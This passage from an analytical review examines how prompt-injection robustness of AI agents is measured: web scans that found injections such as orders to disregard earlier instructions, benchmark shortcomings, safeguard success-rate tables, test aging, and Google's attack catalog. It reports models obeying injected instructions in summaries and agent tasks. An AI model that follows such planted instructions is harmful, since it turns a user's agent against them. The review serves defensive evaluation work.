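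Scans of the web provide a much larger sample. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, and were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

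Most of these injections have little in common with the attacks in a benchmark, which aim to obtain a security code or a bank transfer. Site operators had put 81% of them on their own sites, and 1.8% were in comments or posts by users. After adding results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the injections were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to detect AI visitors and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation.

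Khodayari and colleagues also tested such injections in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarized web pages in four formats. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Summarizing a page is a limited task, so these rates do not show what would happen with an agent that could also send money or email.

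The scan probably understates how sophisticated real attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly, but most of the phrases they searched for do the same. An altered bill like the one AutoDojo wrote for PIGuard contains no such phrase, so the search would have missed it.

Google ran a similar scan of two to three billion pages a month, mainly static sites such as blogs and forums, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google left social media for a separate study and discarded a large number of false positives, many of them security articles that quoted injections as examples. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that the researchers found few attempts to steal data and no significant number of advanced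 attacks. They inferred that attackers were not yet using published research at scale.

That may be changing. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also reported injections in data from its own products. Its article opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples it quotes. A scanner or filter has to distinguish such instructions from attacks.

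The low success rate of attacks in deployment may be due more to attackers' lack of effort than to the models' robustness, so it could rise quickly even if the models don't change.

### Requests that are narrower than real use

A test can also mislead if its tasks are simpler than what users usually ask for. In their review of prompt injection research, Wang and colleagues criticize most benchmarks because the tasks rarely require an agent to follow a configuration file or to choose its next step based on what it has read. AgentDyn makes the same criticism.

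Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task that depend on what the agent reads, and matching attacks. They tested eight defenses on it and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defenses that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

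Developers' own tests can be narrow too. For example, Google tested Gemini with an email that tries to extract private information. The test's invented conversations vary, but the user always asks for a summary of the last email, according to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*.

Two of the three attack programs in this test also see a score for how likely the agent is to obey, which an outsider would not normally have. This makes the attacker stronger than a real one and raises the measured risk. The request is also simpler than many real ones, which may lower the measured risk, but nothing suggests that the two effects cancel out. A low ASR here is good evidence about one serious kind of leak, but weak evidence about an agent asked to deal with everything in an inbox.

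### A bare model and a finished product

Most attacks in public research target a model without the safeguards that its developer adds in production. Anthropic has published a direct comparison of results with and without such safeguards for Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its models act on web pages. In Anthropic's test, an adaptive attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered.

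| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at least 80% for every model. With them, even the weakest combination had a lower ASR than Opus 4.5 without safeguards. A buyer who compared only models without safeguards would have missed the largest difference in the table. But the original safeguards lowered the ASR by only 5% to 22%, so having safeguards is not much evidence by itself that a product is robust.

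The comparison is limited because Anthropic built both the safeguards and the attacker, and the attacker relied on known techniques. Someone who studied the improved safeguards and designed an attack for them might succeed more often.

Later figures make safeguards look less effective. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

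The safeguards therefore prevented about a quarter of the eventual breaches. This test used a different product and twice as many attempts as the browser test, so the two results don't conflict. They show that a single ASR for "Claude Opus 4.6" would mean little, because the same model would look almost unbreakable when used for restricted coding and very weak when allowed to operate a desktop.

Attacks developed on an undefended model may also be the wrong ones for testing a finished system. In their work on AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had broken an undefended Qwen3.6-35B, one per scenario, with a defense installed. Of 351 injections, 7.7% still worked with Progent, 8.3% with ROPE and 2.6% with DRIFT. They treat these rates as lower bounds on what AutoPI could achieve, since nobody revised the injections for these defenses. The defenses also lowered the agent's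 utility by 18 to 32 percentage points.

### What developers report when they release a model

Developers publish some of this information in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's behavior as an agent in Claude Code and when operating a computer. Anthropic ran these agent tests without its production safeguards. It reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

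The same card contains a warning about relying on those tests. Damianakis and Psounis describe how Anthropic trained early versions of the model to recognize injections in tool results, which made those versions more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. Tests with injections only in tool results would have shown an improvement but not the new weakness.

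Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, runtime safeguards, and monitoring after launch. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google rewards its automated attacker for finding new techniques rather than new wordings, but does not publish a list of techniques or say how many the attacker covered. Google gave the general attacker 150 attempts per scenario in its test of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

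Outsiders can't compare the robustness results from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from 15, 100 or 200 attack attempts, depending on the test, and Google's come from 150. The scenarios and safeguards also differ. OpenAI's main results for GPT-5.6 come from GPT-Red, an attacker that only OpenAI can run.

Results from one developer's test of several companies' models are easier to compare, but the figures Schneier quotes come from attacks chosen because they work on many models.

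| Model | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reported large gains over earlier models, but in this table GPT-5.6 Sol is almost exactly as easy to break as GPT-5.5. Training against GPT-Red may have taught the model to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack and little else, or the two companies may have used different settings, numbers of attempts or definitions of success. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which. But a customer who read only OpenAI's results would expect a much larger safety improvement over GPT-5.5 than this table shows.

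### How tests age

Malware researchers have studied aging for longer, partly because they can usually date the files they test. Published Android malware detectors had scores of up to 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these scores were too high because the experiments ignored time.

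Researchers often mix files from several years, train a malware detector on a random part and test it on the rest. The detector may then train on malware from 2016 and be tested on an older member of the same family. A detector in use can't learn from files that don't exist yet, so TESSERACT requires every training file to be older than every test file. It also requires harmless and malicious files to come from the same periods, because otherwise a detector could score well by learning to tell old software from new.

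TESSERACT then tests the detector on one period after another and summarizes the results as the area under the curve over time:

$$\text{AUT}(F,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_k+F_{k+1}}{2}$$

Here $F_k$ is the detector's score in period $k$, and $N$ is the number of periods. If a detector scores 0.9 in the first period, 0.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third, its AUT is 0.7. Testing only in the first period would give 0.9, and a random split might give a similar score. Pendlebury and colleagues applied these rules to three detectors and about 129,000 apps and confirmed that earlier results had been inflated.

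The same mistake is easy to make with prompt injection. If a tester splits a collection of attacks at random, close copies of one message can land in both the training set and the test set, and a filter that has memorized the message will appear to recognize new attacks. A fairer test would be to train a filter on attacks from the first phase of LLMail-Inject and test it on the new ones from the second.

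TESSERACT also requires the test to contain a realistic share of malware. The share of pages with injections can matter just as much when testing a filter for them. If a filter catches 90% of pages with injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pages, about 99% of its alarms are correct in a test where half the pages contain injections. If only eight pages in a million contain them, as in the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, the same filter raises about 10,000 false alarms for every seven correct ones. The share is probably different for emails or shopping sites, but a balanced test would make the filter's alarms look too reliable there too.

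Fixed sets of attacks also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. In Schneier's figures, single attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. The set contains 1,130 attacks, so trying each one once produces about six successes against the older model and two against the newer one. Allowing 15 attempts shows a clearer difference for now, but a few more improvements in the models would leave too few successes to compare.

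### Google Workspace's catalog of attacks

Developers can keep a test useful for longer by adding attacks discovered after release. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office software.

1. Google collects new attacks from four sources: its own human testers, its automated attackers, outside researchers who report weaknesses for a reward, and public reports of attacks on any company's products.
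2. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, classify its technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it. The result goes into a central catalog.
3. A program called Simula generates variants of the catalogued attacks. Google divides these into one set for training defenses and another for testing them.
4. Engineers update the defenses. They can block a specific pattern quickly by changing a setting, while retraining a filter or Gemini itself takes longer.
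5. Google simulates attacks on several Workspace apps, with and without the updated defense, and compares the results.

This process partly addresses several mismatches, because the attacks include ones that outsiders found, the test runs on the finished product, and the collection of attacks keeps growing. Running the same test with and without a defense also shows what that defense contributes. In a related step, Anthropic's alignment tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

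Gavish reports no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the process works. Also, if Simula writes 100 variants of one attack, and some go into the training set and the rest into the test set, a defense can pass by learning that attack. Its score would show that it handles new wordings of a known attack, but not that it can handle one nobody has reported yet.

Google could apply TESSERACT's rule to get a harder test. It could train a defense on everything in the catalog up to the end of June, then measure how often attacks first reported in July and August succeed. The catalog already records when attacks arrive, or easily could. The test would still cover only attacks that someone found and reported, and researchers who work for rewards may look for different weaknesses than criminals exploit.

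### Comparing scores with later breaches

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something that happens later, such as breaches or successful bounty reports. The simplest study would record the ASR of many products at release and check whether products with a higher ASR went on to have more breaches. But a raw count of breaches depends on much more than robustness. The number of reported breaches can be written as

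$$B=N\cdot a\cdot s\cdot d$$

where $N$ is the number of times people use the product and $a$ is the share of those uses in which the agent meets an injection. The share of those injections that succeed is $s$, and $d$ is the share of successes that someone notices and reports. An ASR is an estimate of $s$ alone, and only for attacks like those in the test.

Suppose one product has ten million uses and an $s$ of 2%, and another has one million uses and an $s$ of 10%. If $a$ and $d$ are the same for both, the first will have twice as many reported breaches, although it is five times as robust. Comparing only the number of incidents would make the test's ranking of the two products look backwards. Bounty reports have a similar problem, because a popular product or a larger reward attracts more researchers.

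The measurements above estimate parts of this formula, but none tracks a group of products from their release scores to their later breach counts. Web scans give a rough value of $a$ for ordinary pages, and the trials by Khodayari and colleagues estimate $s$ for crude attacks on summarizing agents. Companies know $N$ for their own products, but outsiders usually don't. The reporting rate $d$ may be the hardest to estimate, because an injection that hides its effects from the user may go unrecorded.

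Even with good records, there may be too few products for a clear answer. If a study of 13 products found a correlation of 0.5 between ASR and later breaches, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.82. Developers also update their safeguards after release, so the version that is breached may differ from the one that was tested. A company could partly avoid these problems by studying successive versions of one product. For example, Google could compare each version's ASR in its Workspace simulations with the number of new weaknesses researchers found in that version per hour of work.

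Until such studies exist for a given test, an easier check is whether different tests rank models similarly. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust of three Claude models in both Anthropic's browser test and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Without safeguards, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the browser test and slightly worse in the Arena, where Haiku ran with extended reasoning and Sonnet did not. Both differences are small, so the order of Haiku and Sonnet remains uncertain.

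Agreement between the two tests would not prove that either predicts breaches, since both could share the same unrealistic assumptions. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of the conflicting forecasts can be right for any one kind of attack in deployment. OpenAI's results imply that fewer injections should succeed against agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol than against agents built on GPT-5.5, while the figures Schneier quotes imply almost no change.
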